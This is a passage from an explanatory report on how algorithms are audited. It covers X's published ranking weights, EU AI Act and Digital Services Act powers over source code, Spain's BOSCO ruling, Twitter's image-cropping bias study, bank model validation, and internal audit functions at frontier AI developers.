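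On 13 August, X added much of what had been missing. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), a Russian trade-press article by Antipov (2026), describes the additions, which include the filters that limit a post's visibility, the code that trains and runs Phoenix (now the ranking model), and the actual ranking weights. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, sharing a post by copying its link 20, and a report to the moderators −234. The multiplier for authors the viewer does not follow is still 0.75.

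People soon misread these numbers too. Since 234 is 468 times 0.5, some of them concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added a note explaining that the program multiplies the weights by predicted probabilities, not by counts of likes and reports. On average, they wrote, a viewer is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it. The two contributions to the score are then

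$$0.5\times0.02=0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad-234\times0.00002\approx-0.0047,$$

so the possible report takes away about half of what the possible like adds.

Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said people can run some of the systems, including the ranker, outside the company. X supplied artificial data and reduced configurations for this purpose. Someone who trains Phoenix on artificial data gets a working ranker, but not the one X trained on its users' behaviour. They can use it to study how the system works, but not to find out why a particular post reached a particular person.

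Outsiders also cannot confirm from the repository that X runs this code with these weights. Someone with access to the live servers would have to compare the running system with the repository, for example with hashes and reproducible builds. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code and invite third parties to check that the live system matched it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) that, as of 25 July, X had not named any auditors or explained how the check would work.

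Outsiders can partly test whether the published code matches the system X runs. According to the code, the feed drops posts more than 48 hours old. If test accounts kept receiving older posts as ordinary recommendations, the published code would be incomplete or out of date. If they received none, that would be consistent with the published code, but also with many other programs. X has also begun to let some users download a summary of the labels it has applied to their account and posts over the past month. Users can compare this summary with the published rules, although X produces both.

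### The limits of a single case

Bekavac and Mayer studied one platform, and X chose what to publish. Many of their dead ends therefore come from the limits of a public release, not of code audits in general. An auditor with confidential access to the production configuration could have found the 30 weights and the switches, and one with access to the models could have tested what the checkmark does.

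The authors call code live if the published pipelines reach it. They could not observe which parts X actually runs. Musk said in 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository they studied has had two substantial updates since its first release. The authors also did not try to read all the code, and they do not estimate how much they missed.

Reading the code also could not have shown how the feed affects people. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, researchers found that switching on the "For You" feed may shift political opinions in a conservative direction, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). The effect persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. Bekavac and Mayer think code audits could help explain such results by showing whether a political skew comes from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights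 or the treatment of paying users. In 2025, most of the evidence needed to decide between these explanations was in the parts of X's system that the company had not released.

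## Laws and court rulings on who may demand source code

X chose how much of its code to publish, but lawmakers and judges can require an organisation to disclose its code. The conditions they set suggest when they think reading the code is justified. In the European Union, the AI Act gives regulators a way to access the code of high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Digital Services Act gives them access to the algorithms of the largest online platforms. Spain's Supreme Court went further in 2025 by ordering the government to give a program's source code to a non-profit organisation.

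### Who assesses a high-risk system under the AI Act

The AI Act classes many AI systems as high-risk in eight areas, including biometrics, education, hiring and policing. Before a provider sells one, someone has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43 determines whether the provider can do this itself or needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has authorised to make such assessments.

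In seven of the eight areas, including hiring, the provider assesses itself. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, prescribes a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". The exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose providers may assess themselves only if they have applied the relevant official standards, according to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system, or the regulator must do so if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the checks that product-safety law already requires, which often involve an outside body. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again, unless it planned and documented the change in advance.

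In the self-assessment described in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, a provider verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. This is an internal audit, mostly of documents, and none of the steps requires anyone to read the code. Dong's experiment showed the weakness of such checks, since comparing records with one another caught no error that appeared in all of them.

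Under the EU AI Act, a notified body gets the training and test data, and if all other reasonable checks prove insufficient, it can demand the trained model and its parameters. The Commission's original 2021 proposal would have let it demand the source code instead. The change suits systems whose behaviour depends on their weights, but it leaves the notified body without an express right to read rules that a programmer wrote.

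### When a regulator may read the code

Once a system is on sale, national regulators called market surveillance authorities can investigate it. They may buy it under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, also gives them full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires.

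To get source code, the authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. Access must be "necessary to assess the conformity of a high-risk AI system", and tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". The authority must keep what it learns confidential. The 2021 proposal required only necessity and a reasoned request, so legislators made code harder to get during negotiations. The text of July 2026 still contains the provision, although DigitalEurope asked for such access to be removed.

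Because the second condition contains the word "or", an authority that suspects a rule affecting 1 applicant in 100,000 can argue that testing is insufficient without first sending 300,000 queries. But it needs a reason for the suspicion. In the case of New York's DNA software, the disagreements between the program and the defence team's replica are the sort of evidence that could have supported a request. Without them, a regulator would have had little evidence to offer.

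The Act puts source code last, after data and tests. That order makes sense for a model that learned its rules from data, but when people wrote the rules by hand, reading the code is often the check that takes the least work. Many programs with handwritten rules fall outside the Act, however, because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules people wrote.

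The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026. The law postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The law did not postpone regulators' powers in Article 74, but a regulator can request code only to check those requirements, so it has little use for this power over a hiring tool until December 2027.

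Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Commission may evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance if the information it has gathered from the provider is insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (ai-act-law.eu). A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

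Unlike Article 74, which applies to the hiring tool, Article 92 does not make source code a last resort. Yet a large language model's code reveals less about its behaviour than the code of most hiring software does, and Article 92 does not mention weights by name. The draft detailed rules covered weights and the infrastructure hosting the model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The Commission has since adopted a regulation on these evaluations, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Its first recital restates the power to request source code.

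### Explanations, data and inspections under the Digital Services Act

The strictest rules of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines, including X, that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year, and regulators can investigate them directly.

Under Article 40, the Commission or the responsible national regulator can require a platform to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems. An explanation can help auditors find their way around 615,000 lines of code, but it can also be wrong, as the New York crime laboratory's account of its DNA software was.

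The Commission's other powers let it examine a platform's systems directly instead of relying on the company's account. During an inspection under Article 69, it can demand access to the platform's IT system and algorithms, and under Article 72 it can order access to databases and algorithms to monitor compliance. Outside experts may assist with both. Neither article uses the term "source code", although it would be hard to give someone access to an algorithm while withholding the program that implements it. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and for access to some of its technical interfaces.

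Researchers are entitled to less access. A national regulator can approve, or "vet", researchers who are independent of commercial interests and want to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. The platform must then give them access to data. The text on researcher access does not mention source code. A supplementary regulation of 2025 gives examples of what researchers may request, including the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of experiments on users. The platform has 15 days to object that disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

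Bekavac and Mayer's narrower requests fit this arrangement better than a request for the whole ranking program. Existing results from a test of X's paid checkmark would clearly count as data. It is less clear that researchers could make X score new pairs of posts, because a right to access data does not obviously include a right to have the company create some.

### BOSCO

Spain's ministry for the ecological transition runs a program called BOSCO, which checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Electricity companies use its results to decide whether to apply the discount, as El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* explains. The program refused some people who were entitled to the discount.

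The Free Software Foundation Europe's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* describes a retired widow whom BOSCO automatically rejected, although her circumstances entitled her to the discount even if her income exceeded the usual limit. After existing recipients had to reapply under new rules, the number of approved beneficiaries fell from 2.4 million to about 1.5 million, although an estimated 4.5 million people met the criteria. These figures do not measure BOSCO's error rate. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) gives different numbers and attributes the drop partly to a complicated application process.

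Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates public bodies, asked the ministry in 2018 for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents showing how it worked. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to release the specification and test results but not the code, which the council considered protected as intellectual property. The council rejected the ministry's security arguments. Civio reported significant errors in BOSCO that year without seeing the code, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

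Civio went to court and lost twice, in December 2021 and April 2024. Both courts accepted the intellectual property argument and also the security arguments that the council had rejected. An IT official at the ministry had argued that someone with the code could mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's machines or access applicants' personal data. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) adds that the government's report also mentioned data held by the tax agency. An expert from the National Cryptologic Centre had testified that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities.

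The Supreme Court overturned these decisions in a judgment dated 11 September 2025. Civio, which won the case, has published a detailed account of the reasoning. On intellectual property, the court found that the government had claimed a possible harm without explaining what it would be. It also gave the claim less weight because the state owned BOSCO and was not selling it. Civio had argued more broadly that a public algorithm resembles a regulation, and that regulations have no copyright (*Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake*, 2025). Civio reports that the court instead based its judgment on a weighing of interests.

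The judges accepted that publishing code can create security risks but thought that designers could generally foresee them and protect the system against them. They reasoned that if the cryptologic expert's argument were enough to refuse access, nobody could ever obtain any government program. They added that outside readers can find vulnerabilities and get them fixed, as had happened with Spain's contact-tracing app during the pandemic. They also distinguished the program from the data it processes, since Civio could read BOSCO's rules without seeing anyone's application.

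The court counted it in favour of disclosure that BOSCO made decisions automatically, gave no reasons, and could repeat a single error across thousands of cases. It also noted that no independent authority supervised such programs. Wisner Glusko (2025) notes in *El impacto del Caso Bosco* that Spanish law requires public bodies that automate decisions to say in advance who will be responsible for supervising the system and, where appropriate, auditing its source code. However, someone named from inside the administration would not be an independent auditor.

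Under the ruling, other public bodies can still argue that a specific risk outweighs the interest in disclosure, so Civio goes a little far in writing that it applies to any public algorithm that affects citizens. Wisner Glusko reports that one Spanish scholar called the judgment a milestone and another called it "más ruido que nueces", roughly "much ado about nothing". The ruling does not bind courts in other countries. FSFE notes that French law has treated source code as a kind of government document since 2016, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. It also notes that a Dutch court refused to release the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates.

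The government has still not handed over the code. Civio's management report recorded that it had not arrived by the end of 2025, and *Te van a deber muchas explicaciones*, a Civio fundraising appeal written after 30 November 2026, lists BOSCO's code as "ordered but not complied with". In August 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) described a €25,000 grant for Civio to document how public bodies were resisting the ruling and to choose two or three cases to take to court.

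There is therefore no code audit of BOSCO, and nobody outside the government can say what one would show. In the widow's case, a reader would find the mistake in a few lines of code if the program checks only income. But the code would look fine if it checks her pension correctly and another agency sent it the wrong record. Civio would need the data, or at least some test cases, to tell these apart.

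### Trade secrets, security and gaming

Private companies have a stronger claim to secrecy than the Spanish ministry had, because a competitor might copy their software. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency*, points out that this protection can last forever and that even a simple decision tree can be a black box to outsiders if its owner keeps it confidential.

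The EU directive on trade secrets allows disclosure to public authorities where EU or national law requires it in the public interest. A company can therefore object to publication, but it has little argument against confidential inspection by a regulator. Leaks are still a concern, because a regulator that holds the code and weights of several competing companies is an attractive target for thieves, and the companies would bear much of the loss. Inspecting the code on the company's own machines, as the pymetrics auditors did, reduces that risk, although it also lets the company watch what the inspector does.

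The security objection to disclosure is strongest when the code contains passwords or when the live system has weaknesses that the owner cannot fix quickly. An organisation can remove passwords before disclosure and delay publication until it has repaired known faults. AI systems now find security flaws in code far faster than people used to, so publication is riskier for a badly maintained system. But the owner can run the same search first, which weakens the case for secrecy.

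"Gaming" means changing one's behaviour to get a better result from the program without deserving it. The extent to which disclosure encourages gaming depends on what information the program uses. The conditions for Spain's electricity discount are public law, so applicants would learn nothing new about how to qualify from BOSCO's code if it applied the law correctly. An applicant who knew that a hiring tool rewarded certain words could add them to a résumé. In a fraud model like Rotterdam's, someone could conceal a fact that raised their score. Age would be hard to change, so disclosing that the model used it would have helped critics of the model more than people trying to game it.

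### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some governments have promised each other not to demand source code from foreign companies. They were mainly worried that countries would make foreign firms hand over technology in return for market access.

Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids a government from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Regulators and courts may still require a company to make code available to the regulator "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, has a narrower ban that covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure.

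The trade agreement between the EU and the UK has a wider ban on demands for source code, which covers more than conditions of sale. It exempts court orders, competition cases, and demands by regulators under laws that protect the public's safety online. It also exempts voluntary access under a commercial contract, including when a government is the buyer.

These exceptions allow most of the code audits described so far, but not every law a legislature might want. Under the North American agreement, a regulator could demand the code of a Canadian hiring tool after complaints about it. A US law that required every foreign vendor to submit its code to a private auditor before selling anything would be much harder to defend, because it would make access a condition of sale and the exception covers disclosure to regulators. Under the EU-UK agreement, it is uncertain whether a check for hiring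 discrimination counts as protecting public safety online, though a government could also try to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support in World Trade Organization talks for a clause limiting when governments can demand source code, saying it wanted to leave room for domestic debate about regulation. The text negotiators published in 2024 did not contain such a clause.

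### Disclosure to everyone or inspection in confidence

Söderlund uses the term "qualified transparency" for an arrangement in which trusted experts see everything and are bound to secrecy. She argues that the AI Act puts this into practice, and that it needs inspectors with technical and legal expertise, impartiality and the power to enforce their conclusions. She doubts that national authorities will find the work easy, because they have so much to supervise and some models are hard to understand even with full access.

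For a private company's hiring tool, confidential inspection is the better starting point. It protects the company's investment and keeps applicants from gaming the tool, and a competent regulator can order changes without publishing the code. But if the regulator finds no problems, the public has to trust that it didn't miss any, because nobody else can check. Secrecy can also keep findings from the people they affect, as it did at first with New York's DNA software.

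BOSCO is close to an ideal case for public disclosure. A program that decides who gets a benefit is applying the law, and people can normally read the law that applies to them. The state loses no sales if someone copies the program, applicants can't do much with the rules except check them, and Spain had no independent inspector who could have read the code instead. Publication also lets many people examine the code, which matters because a single reviewer can miss a fault. Enforcement remains difficult. Although the government lost the case, Civio has to go back to court to enforce the ruling, whereas a regulator can fine a company that withholds its code.

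Many public bodies use software that belongs to a private company. The people affected have as much interest in the rules as BOSCO's applicants do, but the Spanish court's point about state ownership does not support their case for access. A public body can avoid most of this dispute by settling the terms of access before it buys, while the vendor still wants the contract. Even the wide ban in the agreement between the EU and the UK allows a government to negotiate for the code.

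## Internal audits: procedure and company case studies

The vendor of a hiring tool will usually assess its own system under the AI Act, but companies also audit themselves voluntarily. Their staff can examine the training data, consult colleagues, read design documents, and compare early versions of a model with the finished one. They can do all this before launch. If they find that the tool gives unreadable résumés a score of zero, management can delay the release before the flaw affects any applicants.

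In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, argue for internal audits on the grounds that external auditors can see only a model's outputs. This claim is too strong, because outsiders have read the code of pymetrics' hiring tool and New York's DNA software. But they needed an invitation or a court order to do so, and both systems were already in use by then.

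### The SMACTR procedure

Raji and colleagues' SMACTR procedure is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with an invented consultancy, Company X, which has adopted five ethical principles, including privacy, fairness and safety. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and another wants a tool that screens cases for child abuse. A dedicated team of employees audits each product while their colleagues develop it.

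In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm. The product team gives them a requirements document and confirms which principles apply. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes how the product could change people's lives and how severe the harm could be. A bad screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger, which is more severe than a bad smile detector annoying or excluding customers.

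During mapping, the auditors record who worked on the product, draw a map of the engineering system, read the files on earlier versions and interview the engineers. They write up the interviews as a field study, because two teams can make choices that are sensible on their own but cause a failure together. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and deciding which to test first. For the photo booth, the list includes missing the smiles of people with autism and of people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

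During artifact collection, the auditors work through a checklist of documents that the product team should have written. These include a model card, which describes how a model performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes its training data. If any documents are missing, the auditors can sometimes insist that the team write them, or write them themselves. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that 77.8% of the people in the training photos were 45 or younger, which is a reason to test the detector on older faces.

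In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the product fail. They might show the smile detector pictures designed to confuse it, or run the screening tool on varied family profiles to see whether it associates abuse with race or poverty. They record the results and draw up a risk chart that rates each failure as high, medium or low, depending on its likelihood and severity. In the smile detector example, the product works less well for some underrepresented groups.

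The decision comes in the reflection stage. The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix problems. They gather the documents from every stage into a design history file, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions. They also write a summary report. Company X might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off until a customer turns it on, before approving the product. It might cancel the screening tool.

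None of the five stages requires anyone to read the source code, although auditors with this much access could do so. The design history file can contain information missing from the code, such as why the team chose a certain threshold and who agreed to it. But the auditors judge the product by the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues leave open how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so a company that sets a lax limit will pass its own audit. Because Company X is invented, the example provides no evidence of how many real faults the procedure catches or what happens when an executive is impatient to release the product.

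### Twitter's study of image cropping

Twitter used to crop photos automatically for previews. A model gave each point in a photo a "saliency" score, a prediction of how much people would look at it, and the program cropped around the point with the highest score. In autumn 2020, users posted photos of a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person in which the preview showed only the lighter-skinned one. Others complained that the program cropped photos of women to show their bodies instead of their faces. One user ran a test of 92 trials, which was too few to be conclusive.

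Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then investigated in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They sorted photos of celebrities into four groups, Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with between 213 and 1,348 photos in each. For each pair of groups, they drew one photo at random from each group, placed the two side by side and recorded which person the model chose, repeating this 10,000 times.

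The model favoured women over men and, to a lesser extent, white people over Black people. When it had to choose between a white woman and a Black man, it chose the woman 63.5% of the time and the man 36.5%. Expressed as an impact ratio, this is

$$\frac{0.365}{0.635}\approx 0.57$$

which would be well under the 0.8 warning level if the model were selecting job applicants. The margin of error was about one percentage point, but this covers only the luck of the draw among the collected photos. It does not cover the differences between celebrity portraits and the pictures that ordinary users post.

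The researchers also looked for causes. When they scored each photo separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, so the model's scores depended partly on the combined picture. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, and the researchers suspected that high contrast raised the scores. They called this explanation speculative and added that it would not excuse the disparity.

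They also identified a problem in how the program used the scores. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.50, the program crops to the first face every time, despite the tiny difference. If thousands of people share the picture, they all see the same crop. Someone reading the code could have found this rule, but couldn't have learned from it whose faces tend to score higher.

To check the complaint about women's bodies, the researchers examined 100 tall photos of each gender. At most three crops per gender missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since three misses in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

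Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop cropping by saliency and give users more control. They argued that equal rates between groups would not have solved the problem, because a program would still decide how to present people without asking them. In May 2021 Twitter began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped in its mobile apps, a change it had started testing in March. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off the machine-learning ethics team that had led the study.

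Twitter's staff had access to everything and published an unflattering result along with their analysis code, and the company changed its product. But they started only after users had complained about a system already in use, too late to give the early warning that Raji and colleagues hope for. The layoffs also show how easily a company can end this kind of work.

### Model validation in American banks

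Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. From 2011, the main US guidance on checking these models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). One of those two, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced in its *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it was rescinding the earlier guidance.

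The regulators kept the central idea, "effective challenge", which means that experts should criticise a model from its development through its use. These experts need enough knowledge to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They normally validate a model before the bank first uses it, although the bank may use it before validation if the need is urgent and the bank takes extra care. Validation consists of checking the model's design and assumptions, comparing its predictions with what happened, and monitoring it as conditions change.

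Suppose a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default. Of 10,000 borrowers, the bank expects about 200 to do so. If 310 default, and defaults are independent of one another, the excess is

$$\frac{310-200}{\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.02\times0.98}}=\frac{110}{14}\approx 7.9$$

standard deviations, far too much to be chance. The model may have been sound when the bank adopted it and gone wrong because the economy changed. Nobody could have found this by reading the code, which is the same as it was on the first day.

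The regulators write that non-compliance with the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover software that only applies fixed rules, or generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. According to KPMG (2026), they plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

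A bank that buys a model may not receive its code, data or methodology from the vendor. Although the validators work for the bank, they may have to assess the model from outside, relying on tests and on what the vendor tells them. An employer who buys a hiring tool is in the same position.

The Federal Reserve and its partners also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management. A separate department can do careless work, but organisation matters most when a careful review reaches an unwelcome conclusion, because someone then has to decide between the reviewer and the head of lending.

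### Making insiders independent

Many large companies divide risk management into three "lines", a model explained in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). People in the first line make the product and have the main responsibility for its risks. The second line consists of specialists who advise and challenge them. The third line is the internal audit function, a permanent team that checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports directly to the board of directors. Under the bank guidance, internal auditors likewise judge whether the validators' work is rigorous rather than repeating it.

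Not every audit by a company's own staff is an "internal audit" in this sense. Twitter's researchers audited internally, but their paper doesn't suggest that they reported to the board. Schuett thinks the reporting line matters because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. For example, an executive may report that the risks of a new model are acceptable, and the head of internal audit can tell the board if the method behind that report is flawed.

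Auditors also need some independence from the product they review. The engineers who built a model often understand it best, but if they move to the audit team, they may end up reviewing their own work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest a cooling-off period before these engineers audit controls they helped design.

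A reporting line is of little use if management can cut the audit team's budget or dissolve the team. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main association, therefore expects the board to approve the team's budget and any decision to appoint or dismiss its head. Management can still influence the team informally. Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for internal auditors, and for this reason wants outside auditors as well.

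Finally, anyone who knows about a problem needs a safe way to report it. Schuett proposes that internal auditors receive such reports, since they do not answer to the manager concerned and can pass sensitive information to the board without making it public. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the report concerns the executive in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. AIWI, which commented on an earlier version of the reporting rules, pointed out that they cover only breaches of this policy and are not a complete whistleblowing policy.

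Most of the evidence that internal audits work comes from ordinary companies. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention. These studies do not concern AI, and they do not establish how much the auditors contribute, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

### Internal audit at frontier AI developers

Schuett found no public sign that any developer of the most advanced models had an internal audit function. He argued that these companies needed one because they make high-stakes judgements about their own products. A developer that has promised to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, for example, has a strong financial reason to find them adequate. Internal auditors could attend the meetings about whether to pause, interview staff and check whether the promise affected the decision.

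Schuett is cautious about how much internal audit teams would achieve. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, directors reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Schuett thinks this shows why boards need their own sources of information, but doubts that anyone can say what an audit team would have changed. He also expects a shortage of people who understand both auditing and advanced AI.

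Gomez and colleagues work out what such a team could examine:

- The model itself, including whether tests for dangerous abilities are accurate. These audits give the most direct evidence about the danger, but they are expensive, delay releases and go out of date quickly.
- The systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of the weights. Auditors can borrow established methods from computer security, but cannot learn from these systems how dangerous the model is.
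- The company's decision-making, including who can approve a release and who can stop it. This is the cheapest kind of audit, and its findings last longest, but good procedures on paper can hide technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented policies and still left known security holes open.

Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three models could appear between audits. They suggest supplementing the yearly audits with quick six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or an unexpected jump in ability. They prefer a permanent internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed.

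Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can decide who does the work. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole.

The companies have since described some of their arrangements. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI promises continuing legal and compliance reviews and an assessment of the framework at least every 12 months. It also says it will draw up a corrective plan if it finds that it has not met its commitments under the EU code. The framework does not mention an internal audit function. OpenAI has also advertised for two audit leaders, one for operations and compliance and one for finance and operations,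 with reporting to executives, regulators and the board. These roles could be the start of an audit function, but auditors of finance and operations do not necessarily examine model safety.

Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy but doesn't specify who does them. About once a year, it will also commission an outside review that covers only whether it followed its procedures. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board usually hears about it afterwards. However, the board must approve the assessment if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. These arrangements don't include a separate audit team that answers to the board.

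OpenAI had a specialised team, Preparedness, that tested whether its models could assist in biological or cyber attacks. According to a blog post by Goryachev (2026), *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, the company dissolved the team in August 2026 and moved its work into other groups before a planned stock market listing. The tests may well continue, but if the testers now answer to managers responsible for launching products, they have lost some of their independence.

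### The case for self-assessment and the case against

Confidentiality is companies' most persuasive reason for keeping audits internal. An internal auditor works on the company's own secure machines, so the weights and code never leave them. Gomez and colleagues think that outsourcing the whole audit may be impractical for developers whose models would be dangerous if malicious people obtained them. But external auditors can use those machines too, so confidentiality is a better reason to control their access than to refuse it.

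Whether internal audits cost less than external ones is less clear. An outside team has to learn how a complicated system works before it can find faults, while an internal team learns this once and keeps the knowledge. However, a permanent team takes time to build and has to be paid between audits, so a small vendor with one hiring tool may spend less by bringing in an outside auditor for a month. A company's cost comparison also leaves out the applicants, who bear much of the harm when a cheap audit misses a fault.

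Internal auditors can also start without negotiating a contract and can test a model several times before release, which helps when a product changes every few weeks. But a quick audit protects people only if the company waits for the results and acts on them. Schuett thinks internal auditors might have delayed the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by weeks or months, even though the company had already spent six months on safety work. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company.

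Critics object that internal auditors are judging their own company's work. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and warn that audits can turn into reputation management. Defenders reply that a team can be independent of the product's developers without being independent of the company, and that outsiders have conflicts of interest too, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks hiring outsiders solves the problem, but it does not show that employees are more honest, and a company controls its employees' careers as well as their pay. Schuett himself does not want to rely on voluntary audits and expects regulation to be necessary eventually.

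The other common objection is that companies keep the results private. A private audit can still protect the public if it leads a company to cancel a harmful product, and staff may speak more freely if they do not expect their words to be published. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company fixed a fault or ignored it. In February 2026, for instance, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance", which gave outsiders no evidence to check. A regulator with access to the internal records would be much better placed to settle the dispute, so an internal audit is more useful if the company has to keep the file and produce it on request.

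### When the company chooses what to publish

Suppose a company carries out 20 internal audits and finds serious faults in five products. It publishes all 15 clean results and one of the five bad ones. Even if every published report is accurate, readers see faults in one of 16 audits, about 6%, when the true figure is 25%. Company case studies therefore cannot show how often internal audits find faults, or how often companies fix them.

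Company case studies can show what internal audits can achieve. Twitter's study is good evidence that employees can measure a bias in their employer's product, publish the finding and see the product change. The result is easier to believe because it embarrassed the company and because outsiders could use the published code to repeat the analysis. A finding of no bias, published without code or data, would deserve less trust, even if the auditors had been just as careful.

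Companies can also be selective about the failures they admit. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed its own policy during the first year. It listed four shortcomings, including a round of safety tests finished three days after the three-month deadline and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months. The extension may have been justified, since rushed tests can be poor tests. But the same company set the rule, found the breach, judged its seriousness and relaxed the rule, and nobody outside could tell whether the list was complete.

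Companies can reduce this problem by committing to publication before they know the results. Anthropic now promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so it cannot skip a bad period without breaking a public commitment. It also promises to disclose where it has removed material from the public version, and to show the full text to at least 200 employees. These employees are insiders, but misleading the public is harder when that many people know what the original said.

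## Life-cycle audits: procedure and findings from public audit offices

Public audit offices examine public administration on behalf of parliaments. They can usually demand an agency's records and normally publish their findings, whereas companies decide which of their internal audits to publish. Several of these offices now audit algorithms, and their reports provide much of the published evidence on life-cycle audits.

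### One benefits model, stage by stage

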